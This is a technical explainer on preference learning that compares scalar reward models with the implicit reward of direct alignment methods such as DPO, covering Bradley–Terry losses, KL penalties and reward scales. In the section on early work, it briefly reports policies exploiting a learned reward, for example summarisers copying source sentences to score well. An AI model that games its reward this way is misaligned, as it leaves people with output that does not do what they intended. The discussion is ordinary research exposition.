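# Scalar reward models and implicit rewards in preference learning: losses, reward scales and over-optimisation

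## Preference pairs and two ways to score a response

Preference learning trains a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers use it late in training, once the model can predict text and follow simple instructions, to make its answers more like the ones people prefer. In the older of two methods, developers first fit a separate network, the scalar reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. They then train the language model to write responses that get high numbers. In the newer method, they train the language model directly on the judgements. They can still score a response by dividing its probability after this training by its probability before, taking the logarithm, and multiplying by a constant. Researchers call this score the implicit reward.

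Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that the same language model, data and loss function can produce either score, and only the way of computing the reward differs. But their sizes are not comparable, and the two scores often disagree about responses unlike those in the training data.

### The probability of a whole response

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Inside, a neural network turns the text into a list of numbers (the hidden representation), a matrix turns that list into one raw score per token, and a function named softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. To generate a response, a program draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.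 The probability of a whole response is therefore a product with one factor per token:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{|y|} \pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_k$ its $k$-th token and $y_{<k}$ the tokens before that one.

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.09, the product of the three. Real responses often have hundreds of tokens, and 200 tokens with probability 0.6 each give a product of about $4 \times 10^{-45}$, so it is standard to work with logarithms. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, which for the short response is −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.72 in probability. The 200-token response has a log-probability of −102 nats, even though it may be a good response. An extra token can never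 raise the total, so raw log-probability depends heavily on length and is a poor measure of quality. It is more informative when compared with a baseline.

The baseline is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this training began. The policy is the language model in training, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The term comes from reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and reward, and means a rule for choosing actions. In this case, an action is a response. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started the policy as a copy of the original language model. Later work usually starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers.

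As training goes on, policy and reference drift apart, and the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures the drift. It is the average difference in log-probability over responses that the policy itself generates:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Suppose only two responses are possible. The reference model gives each 50%, and training moves the policy to 90% and 10%. The KL divergence is then 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Swapping their roles gives about 0.51 nats, and because of this asymmetry Lambert warns in *Lecture 1* of a 2026 course on RLHF that the common phrase "KL distance" is loose. In practice, Ziegler and colleagues steered one set of runs towards a KL divergence of 8 nats.

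### Preference pairs

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response explains how air molecules scatter short wavelengths; the other trails off into "it's basically just physics". The annotator chooses the first. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes its name from people's comparisons, but AI models now do much of the labelling.

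In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues asked people to score responses with absolute numbers, but people found it hard to give consistent ones. Comparisons are easier, though a pair records only which response won, not by how much. Collection formats vary. Ziegler's labellers picked the best of four responses, and other teams have collected full rankings, which can be broken down into pairs.

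People also disagree, even when they try to apply the same standard. On four-way comparisons of sentiment and of summaries, researchers on Ziegler's team agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. No score could predict every choice in such data, so any score fitted to it has to predict the probability that a response wins.

### From margins to probabilities

Nearly all of this work borrows its formula from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on paired comparisons; the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had studied the same model for tournaments in the 1920s. Each item has a positive strength, and item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i / (p_i + p_j)$. Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward $r$ gives the form in use today:

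$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "wins against", and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The inverse of the sigmoid turns a probability into log-odds. The Bradley–Terry model therefore makes one assumption: the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference between their rewards. For a preference pair, this difference (chosen minus rejected) is the margin.

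| Margin | Odds that the chosen response wins | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 95% |

A margin of −1 gives 27%, which is 100% minus the 73% for a margin of 1. The curve flattens quickly. Going from a margin of 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points, while going from 3 to 4 adds only about 3. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points predicts the chance of winning. A margin of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

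The preference probability depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of an online textbook, notes that adding the same constant to every score leaves every preference probability unchanged. Rewards of 2 and 1, for example, give the same probability as rewards of 102 and 101. A single reward of 7 is therefore informative only when compared with the reward of another response to the same prompt. The shared constant is called the offset, and the preference pairs do not determine it.

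The model also assumes that each response has a single score, which rules out cycles in which A tends to beat B, B beats C and C beats A. It assumes that all raters share the same scores, too. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, list both among the assumptions that real preferences break. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, call the model unreasonable for data pooled across raters, which at scale means nearly all data, though they use it for most of their analysis. If half the raters favour a response by a margin of 3 and the other half oppose it by 3, the pooled preference is 50% and the fitted margin is 0, the same as if every rater were indifferent.

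Some raters will also press the wrong button by mistake, however large the margin, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance of a random answer, which caps the predicted probability at 95%. Such faults affect what people can expect from either reward, but they are unlikely to explain a difference between the two, because both usually rest on the same Bradley–Terry assumption.

### Reward first, or policy first

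RLHF takes the pairs and fits the scalar reward model first. That model is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, and fitting it means adjusting the network until chosen responses tend to score above rejected ones. The second stage trains the policy on fresh responses of its own, with this objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

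The policy should earn a high average reward without moving far from the reference model, and beta sets the penalty for moving away, in units of reward per nat. If the reward model scores the responses in the earlier two-response example 1 and 0, moving from an even split to 90% and 10% raises the average reward from 0.5 to 0.9 and takes the policy 0.37 nats from the reference model. At a beta of 0.1, the penalty is 0.04, much smaller than the 0.4 gain in reward. At a beta of 2, the penalty is 0.74, so the policy does better on this objective by keeping the even split than by making this move.

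Ziegler and colleagues applied the penalty by subtracting $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ from the reward of each response. They wanted it to keep the responses varied and to keep the policy in the range where the reward model was still valid. In their writing-style tasks, labellers judged only style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic. They explain that without such a constraint, a policy trained to maximise a sentiment score would write incoherent text.

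Direct alignment puts that same quantity to another use. There is no separate reward model and no second stage. Training adjusts the policy on a fixed set of preference pairs until the log-ratio of the chosen response tends to exceed that of the rejected one, and the implicit reward is

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The implicit reward is positive if a response has become more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if it has become less probable. Direct alignment scores responses with the same log-ratio that RLHF uses to penalise the policy for moving away from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) justified this use in *Direct Preference Optimization* by showing that the best policy for the KL-penalised objective determines the underlying reward, up to an offset for each prompt.

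### Where the two routes came from

Modern RLHF began with video games and simulated robots. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of clips one or two seconds long and used the Bradley–Terry model to fit a reward to their choices, while training the agent on that reward. People had to judge less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. About an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour that is hard to specify with a handwritten reward.

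Two years later Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models, using a KL penalty from earlier work on music and dialogue. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to change the style of the text. Summarising was harder. After 60,000 comparisons the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, possibly because labellers used copying as a quick check for accuracy. This was an early hint that a policy can score well on a learned reward without quite doing what people intended.

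The recipe became standard with InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team hired 40 contractors, fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers, fitted a reward model to rankings of its outputs, and then used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model to score higher on that reward model. Labellers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

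Direct alignment dates from May 2023, when Rafailov and colleagues released direct preference optimisation (DPO). Lambert says in *Lecture 6* of the same course that many groups outside the large companies were then struggling to reproduce RLHF. People did not find data and settings that made DPO work until about that autumn, but in 2024 it dominated preference training among open models. Most of the variants that followed applied a different loss function to the same log-ratios. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), gave this family of methods its name.

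Both routes remain in use. Swamy and colleagues observed in 2025 that developers of the most capable models almost always fit a reward model first. Lambert estimates that DPO achieves roughly 80% or more of the final performance for far less cost and effort, and thinks reinforcement learning generally performs better, though the evidence is mixed. Preference training remains one of several training stages, but since 2025 attention has moved towards rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, and towards training agents over many steps.

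Papers use different names for the two rewards. Razin and colleagues use EX-RM for the explicit, scalar kind and IM-RM for the implicit kind. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) uses EXRM and DPORM. Swamy and colleagues use "global" and "local" reward models, and their basic local version is the sum of token log-probabilities, without a reference model. "Reward model" alone nearly always means the scalar kind.

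The two routes share the same pairs and preference model, so they differ in how they turn a response into a number and in what training then does with that number. One number is the output of a network built to score responses, while the other records how far training has shifted a response's probability. We therefore need to ask what each number measures, what sets its scale given that the pairs leave the offset open, and what happens to the quality of the responses when training keeps pushing the number up. Rafailov and colleagues found in 2024 that policies trained by direct alignment, which skips the reward model, also get worse when training takes them too far from the reference model.

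## The scalar reward model and its pairwise loss

A scalar reward model is a language model without the matrix that turns the final hidden representation into one raw score per token. To build the reward model for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues removed that matrix from their fine-tuned model and trained the rest to output a single number. The usual replacement is a linear head, which is a list of weights $w$ as long as the hidden representation, plus a constant $b$:

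$$r(x,y) = w^\top h(x,y) + b$$

Here $h(x,y)$ is the hidden representation at the last token. These models process text from left to right, so each token's representation depends only on the text up to that point, and only the last one can reflect the prompt and the full response. Lambert describes this as the default design in open software.

With a hidden representation of 3,000 numbers and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the swap replaces an output matrix of 300 million weights with a head of 3,000. A reward model therefore relies almost entirely on what the language model could already represent, although training usually adjusts the earlier layers too. The reward model can also be much smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, partly to save computing power and partly because training a 175-billion-parameter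 reward model could be unstable.

### The loss and its gradient

Training looks for the parameters that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model. Write $m = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)$ for the margin between the chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected response $y_r$. The model gives the observed choice a probability of $\sigma(m)$. The probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms, and taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, with one loss per pair:

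$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m) = \log\left(1 + e^{-m}\right)$$

Both forms appear in the literature and are identical. The logarithm matters because, as Lambert notes, maximising the average probability would be a different objective. Moving a badly misranked pair from 1% to 2% raises the average probability as much as moving an easy one from 98% to 99%. With the logarithm, the first move cuts the loss by 0.69 and the second by 0.01.

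Differentiating the loss with respect to the margin gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial m} = \sigma(m) - 1$$

Gradient descent raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected one, each with a weight of $1 - \sigma(m)$. This gradient weight is the probability the model currently gives to the wrong outcome.

| Margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3.049 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
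| 1 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.05 |

A pair whose two responses get the same score from the model has about ten times the weight of a pair that the model ranks correctly by a margin of 3. The weight never reaches zero, so if every rater agrees about a pair, more training always widens its margin a little. This is one reason scores can keep growing.

When raters disagree, the margin $m$ settles at a finite value. If 70% of them choose A over B, their choices push the margin up with weight $1 - \sigma(m)$, and the other 30% push it down with weight $\sigma(m)$. The net push is $0.7 - \sigma(m)$, which is zero when $\sigma(m) = 0.7$. This happens at a margin of about 0.85, the log-odds of a 70% chance.

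In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved that the expected loss equals a constant plus the average KL divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the dataset. If the Bradley–Terry assumption holds and the network is flexible enough, the best fit recovers the true probability for every pair that raters compare. If the assumption fails, training finds the closest Bradley–Terry approximation, giving more weight to pairs that are compared more often.

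### A classifier of pairs

This is ordinary binary classification. The input is a pair of responses in arbitrary order, and the label is whether the first one won. Logistic regression, the standard method, computes a number from the input and turns it into a probability with the sigmoid. The loss is the negative log-probability of the true label. For a reward model, the number is the difference between the two responses' scores. With a linear head, this difference is $w^\top(h_c - h_r)$, where $h_c$ and $h_r$ are the two hidden representations. The constant $b$ cancels, so this loss never changes it.

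Preference datasets need this kind of model because they contain few comparisons per response. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) note that each response in a typical preference dataset appears in just one comparison, whereas Chatbot Arena, a public contest between language models, had 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. If every response had its own free score, training would raise the winner's score and lower the loser's without limit, and a new response would have no score. A network avoids these problems because all responses share its weights, so a comparison between two responses also changes the scores of similar ones. Sun and colleagues prove that, under smoothness assumptions, the fitted reward approaches the true one up to a constant as comparisons accumulate.

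Subtracting one score from another limits which preferences the model can represent, however. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, point out that a pairwise classifier could process both responses together and output any function of the two. It could therefore represent cyclic preferences, which are impossible with a single score per response. RLHF still uses a single score because policy training requires one number to maximise.

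The same loss is also contrastive. It can be written as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}}$$

which is the loss for picking the chosen response out of a line-up of two. Contrastive learning trains a network to pick the right item, the positive example, from a set that also contains wrong ones, the negatives. Its best-known loss, InfoNCE, has the same form with more terms in the denominator. A preference pair supplies one negative.

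Pukdee and colleagues take the connection further. Suppose that, for each prompt, the chosen response comes from one distribution, $p_+$, and the rejected response comes independently from another, $p_-$. Then the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, and the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)} + \text{constant}$$

A response that is three times as common among winners as among losers gets a score of log 3, or about 1.1, plus the constant. Developers can create such data by taking the chosen responses from a good generator and the rejected ones from a bad generator. The reward then measures how much more likely the good generator is than the bad one to write a given response, so it also reflects incidental differences in style between them. Pukdee and colleagues remark that this ratio resembles the implicit reward, which is also the logarithm of a ratio of two distributions.

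### Other functions of the margin

The logistic loss belongs to a family of losses of the form $g(m)$, where $g$ is a function of the pair's margin $m$. Counting mistakes directly, with a loss of 1 for a misranked pair and 0 otherwise, gives training no gradient to follow because that function is flat almost everywhere. Tang and colleagues explain the usual losses as workable substitutes for it. They require $g$ to slope downwards at zero, so that training increases the margin of a tied pair.

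The choice of $g$ changes what a margin means. The table shows the margin that minimises each loss for a single pair when 70%, 95% or all of the raters choose the same response.

| Loss | $g(m)$ | 70% agree | 95% agree | All agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $\log(1+e^{-m})$ | 0.85 | 2.94 | no limit |
| Exponential | $e^{-m}$ | 0.42 | 1.47 | no limit |
| Squared | $(m-1)^2$ | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1 |
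| Hinge | $\max(0, 1-m)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 or more |

Only the logistic loss gives a margin equal to the log-odds. The exponential loss gives half the log-odds, and the squared loss gives the difference between the two vote shares, which is 0.40 for a 70–30 split. Tang and colleagues show that the reward learned with the squared loss tracks a response's average chance of beating a randomly drawn one, even if the Bradley–Terry assumption doesn't hold. The hinge loss gives the same margin for a 70% majority as for a 95% one, so its margin indicates only which response the majority preferred.

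The squared loss is familiar from identity preference optimisation (IPO), a direct alignment method. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that Azar and colleagues devised IPO because they were concerned that DPO could push a policy towards giving a single response all the probability. They set out instead to maximise the chance of beating a fixed opponent while staying close to the reference model, and derived a squared loss that penalises a margin for overshooting its target. The drawback is that every pair has the same target. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes that this strengthens the training signal for pairs whose true margin is below the target and weakens it for pairs whose true margin is above. That paper puts the target at 1/2 rather than 1, but only because it defines beta differently.

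The hinge loss comes from SLiC, short for sequence likelihood calibration. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) applied it to plain log-probabilities, with no reference model. The loss for a pair fell to zero once the chosen summary's log-probability exceeded the rejected one's by at least 1 nat. A second term trained the policy on example summaries to keep it near its starting point, which avoided keeping a second copy of the model in memory. Later papers usually write the hinge loss with the log-ratio to a reference model.

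Any of these functions works with either kind of reward. Rafailov and colleagues wrote direct alignment in 2024 as one general loss, in which $g$ is applied to the difference between two implicit rewards:

$$g\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Using the logistic function for $g$ gives DPO, the squared function gives IPO and the hinge gives SLiC. Replacing the two implicit rewards with the outputs of a linear head gives the loss for a scalar reward model, so the two approaches differ more in how they compute the score than in the loss. The choice of $g$ also seems to matter little in practice if beta is tuned for each function, since Tang and colleagues found similar performance when they did this for several of these functions in training policies to summarise text.

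Some datasets also record how strongly a rater preferred the winner. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a number based on that strength from the margin before applying the logistic loss. If a rater graded the chosen response 5 and the rejected one 2, the number could be 3, which would raise the gradient weight of a pair with equal rewards from 0.50 to 0.95. According to Lambert, Meta dropped the term for Llama 3 because its improvements diminished after scaling up.

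### From pairs to ranked lists

Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank four to nine responses for each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. When they shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single epoch, because each response could appear in as many as eight updates. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same update and averaging their losses. This also required less computation, since nine passes through the network were enough for all 36 pairs.

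The Plackett–Luce model handles a ranking without splitting it into pairs. It treats the ranking as a series of choices, in which the rater picks the best of all $K$ responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the top response comes first with probability 0.67, and the middle one then beats the last with probability 0.73, so the full ranking has a probability of 0.49 and a loss of 0.72. With only two responses, the formula reduces to the pairwise loss. Lambert gives the Starling chat models as an early example of the formula's use.

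### Labelling responses one at a time

A simpler method ignores the pairing. It labels every chosen response "good" and every rejected response "bad", and fits a classifier to predict the label of one response at a time. The two responses in a pair then contribute

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)\big) - \log\Big(1 - \sigma\big(r(x,y_r)\big)\Big)$$

The margin no longer appears. Adding a constant to both scores changes this loss, so the labels do determine the offset.

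Sun and colleagues interpret such a score as the log-odds of winning against a random opponent. Suppose half the responses to a prompt have a Bradley–Terry reward of 3 and the other half have 0. A better response wins 95% of its comparisons with worse ones and 50% of those with its equals, or about 73% overall, which is a log-odds of 0.98. A worse response has a log-odds of −0.98. The classifier therefore ranks the two kinds correctly but scores them only 1.95 apart, although the log-odds of a better response beating a worse one is 3.

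The offset does not measure absolute quality either, because each pair has one response labelled good and one labelled bad, even if both are excellent. Labels of absolute quality need a fixed standard, such as correctness. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which developers train on solutions marked correct or incorrect. The sigmoid of such a model's score estimates the probability that the solution is correct, so a single score is meaningful by itself.

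Sun and colleagues compared the two methods in more than 12,000 runs, using a gold reward model (a trusted model that stands in for human judgement) to label the pairs and grade the results. They generated 500 responses per prompt and kept the one that each trained model scored highest. The single-response classifiers generally picked better responses and coped better with wrong labels, but the pairwise loss did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. However, they trained small models on fixed text representations rather than whole language models. The test also depends only on the order of the scores, so it could not detect any harm from compressed gaps between scores. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to get the order right. That is enough for picking the best response from a list, but not for training with a KL penalty, where the size of the reward differences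 affects how far the policy moves.

Zhao and colleagues got a different result with full language models. They trained one model to label a single summary "Good" or "Bad" and another to compare two summaries side by side. On held-out human judgements, the single-summary model was right 71.34% of the time and the side-by-side model 73.23%. They used each model to select training pairs for a policy. Human raters preferred the policy from the side-by-side model to an earlier RLHF model 66% of the time, against 56% for the policy from the single-summary model, but this difference was not statistically significant. The result is only indirect evidence for the pairwise loss, because a model that processes both summaries together has information that a scalar reward model lacks.

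### Weak gradients for similar responses

The gradient weight describes how the loss changes with the margin. How much the network's parameters move also depends on how strongly the margin responds to them. For the linear head, the full gradient is

$$\nabla_w \mathcal{L} = -\big(1 - \sigma(m)\big)\,(h_c - h_r)$$

The length of the head's gradient is the gradient weight times the distance between the two hidden representations. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2026) identified this as a bias in the standard loss. Suppose the model gives equal rewards to the two responses in each of two pairs, so that the weight is 0.5 for both pairs. The model is equally wrong about both, but if the representations are 10 units apart in the first pair and 1 unit apart in the second, the head's gradient has a length of 5 for the first and 0.5 for the second. For the layers below the head,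 the distance sets only an upper bound on the gradient's length, and only if the representations vary smoothly. However, when Xie and colleagues measured whole gradients, they found that the gradient still grew with distance among pairs with nearly the same margin.

The pairs that receive weak gradients are often the ones that need the finest judgement. In RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, a safety pair may set a refusal against a harmful answer, which has little text in common with it. A reasoning pair may consist of two almost identical programs, one of which has a bug. Xie and colleagues found that the reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the weakest gradients of the four categories.

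Their remedy, NormBT, multiplies the loss for each pair by

$$\frac{\mu}{\lVert h_c - h_r \rVert + \epsilon}$$

where $\mu$ is a running average of the distance and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Pairs with similar responses count for more and pairs with very different ones for less, at almost no computing cost. Xie and colleagues tested it with two base models, of about 2 and 3 billion parameters, and two datasets of 80,000 pairs. Accuracy on reasoning pairs rose in all four combinations, by between 3 and 8 percentage points, and the average over all categories rose by about one to two points. The largest gain on reasoning, from 67.1% to 74.6%, came with small losses on chat and safety. NormBT also picked better responses from lists of up to 402, according to a gold reward model.

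The running average was essential. Without it, average accuracy in one setting fell to 67.8%, below the 72.3% of the standard loss. The method also relies on careful labels. Two responses can have similar representations because one contains a subtle but decisive error, or because they are about equally good. In the second case the label is nearly random, and a larger weight amplifies noise. Xie and colleagues' argument concerns well-curated datasets, where they expect decisive errors to be common.

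### What a score means

With the logistic loss, the difference between two responses' scores for the same prompt estimates the log-odds that one is preferred to the other, not how much better it is. A trivial flaw can produce a large difference because everyone notices it, while a serious factual error that most raters miss can produce a small difference or even one that favours the response with the error. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry model by assuming that each rater compares the true qualities of the two responses after adding a personal bias to each, and that the difference between these biases follows a standard logistic distribution. Rewards are then measured relative to the spread of the raters' biases.

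Large score differences are also imprecise. An error of one percentage point in the estimated probability changes the difference by 0.04 near 50%, but by 0.70 between 98% and 99%. A difference of 5 is good evidence that raters would prefer the first response, but the exact figure means little.

Because the pairs do not fix the offset, a single score has no meaning alone. The sigmoid of a score gives the probability that the response beats another response to the same prompt with a score of exactly 0. That other response could be good or bad, so this is not the probability that the first response is good. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all scores by one constant so that human-written examples averaged 0, but a single constant cannot correct offsets that differ between prompts. Scores of 4 for a poem and 2 for a proof therefore do not show that the poem is better.

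Comparing responses to different prompts would supply the missing information. Sun and colleagues trained reward models on such comparisons, and these models picked better responses than models trained on pairs from the same prompt, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar. Their labels came from a gold reward model, which can score any text on one scale. It is unclear whether people could consistently compare responses to different prompts, such as a poem and a proof.

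## The implicit reward and when it matches a scalar reward model

Direct alignment has no head that outputs a score, so the reward has to be computed from the policy's probabilities. The formula, beta times a log-ratio, comes from solving the RLHF objective exactly for the optimal policy, then rearranging the solution to express the reward in terms of that policy. The exact solution was already known in reinforcement learning. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it this way and turned the result into a training method.

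### The best policy for a given reward

Take one prompt and a fixed reward. The RLHF objective is an average over the policy's own responses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum, and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

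This looks like a KL divergence, except that the values in the denominator don't generally add up to one. Dividing them by their sum, $Z(x)$, makes them a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The policy affects only the KL divergence, which is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy. Each response's probability under $\pi^*$ is its reference probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

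Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, and beta is 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Scalar reward | Reference × $e^{r}$ | Optimal probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2 | 3.695 | 0.784 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.173 | −0.55 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.042 | −1.55 |

The products add up to $Z = 4.71$. The optimal policy has an average reward of 1.74 and a KL penalty of 0.19, which leaves 1.55. Staying at the reference model gives 1.30. Putting all the probability on A gives 1.31, because the penalty of 0.69 cancels most of the gain in reward.

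With real language models, nobody can compute $Z$, because it is a sum over all possible responses. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{1000}$ responses of 200 tokens. RLHF therefore uses reinforcement learning to move towards $\pi^*$ step by step.

### From the policy back to the reward

Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

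The first term is the implicit reward. The second is an offset that is the same for every response to the prompt. In the example, the offset is ln 4.71, or 1.55. Adding it to the implicit rewards of 0.45, −0.55 and −1.55 gives the scalar rewards of 2, 1 and 0.

In a margin, the offset cancels:

$$r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

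A scores 1 higher than B and 2 higher than C on either scale, so both rewards predict that raters will prefer A to B 73% of the time and A to C 88% of the time. The sum that made the optimal policy impossible to compute cancels, so the Bradley–Terry probability depends only on two language models.

The identity also holds for a policy that nobody has optimised, because any policy is optimal for its own implicit reward at the same beta and with the same reference model. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) relies on this fact in a setting without human raters. The method runs several automatic checks on each response, such as the tests for a program. One response counts as better than another only if it passes every check that the other passes and at least one more. The method uses implicit rewards as the scores in a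 Plackett–Luce model and raises the total probability of all rankings that agree with these comparisons. With a single comparison, it reduces to DPO.

### The DPO loss and its gradient

To train a policy, DPO puts the implicit rewards into the pairwise logistic loss and replaces the unknown optimal policy with the one in training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

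Training usually starts from the reference model itself. Every log-ratio is then zero, so every pair begins with a margin of 0, a loss of 0.693 and a gradient weight of 0.5. With $\hat m$ for the implicit margin, the gradient for one pair is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\big(1 - \sigma(\hat m)\big)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_r \mid x)\big]$$

The reference model affects only the weight, because its own probabilities are fixed. A step of gradient descent increases the chosen response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's, and pushes hardest on pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate when they left out the weight. (An appendix to their paper prints the weight with the two responses swapped, which would favour pairs that the model already ranks correctly.)

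The weight is the same function of the margin as in a scalar reward model. The difference lies in what it multiplies. For a linear head it multiplies $h_c - h_r$, which compares two whole responses. For a policy it multiplies the gradients of two log-probabilities, and each of those is a sum over tokens. If training changes only the output matrix, the gradient of one response's log-probability is

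$$\sum_{k} \big(e_{y_k} - \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)\, h(x, y_{<k})^\top$$

Here $e_{y_k}$ is a list with a 1 for the token that actually occurs and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary.

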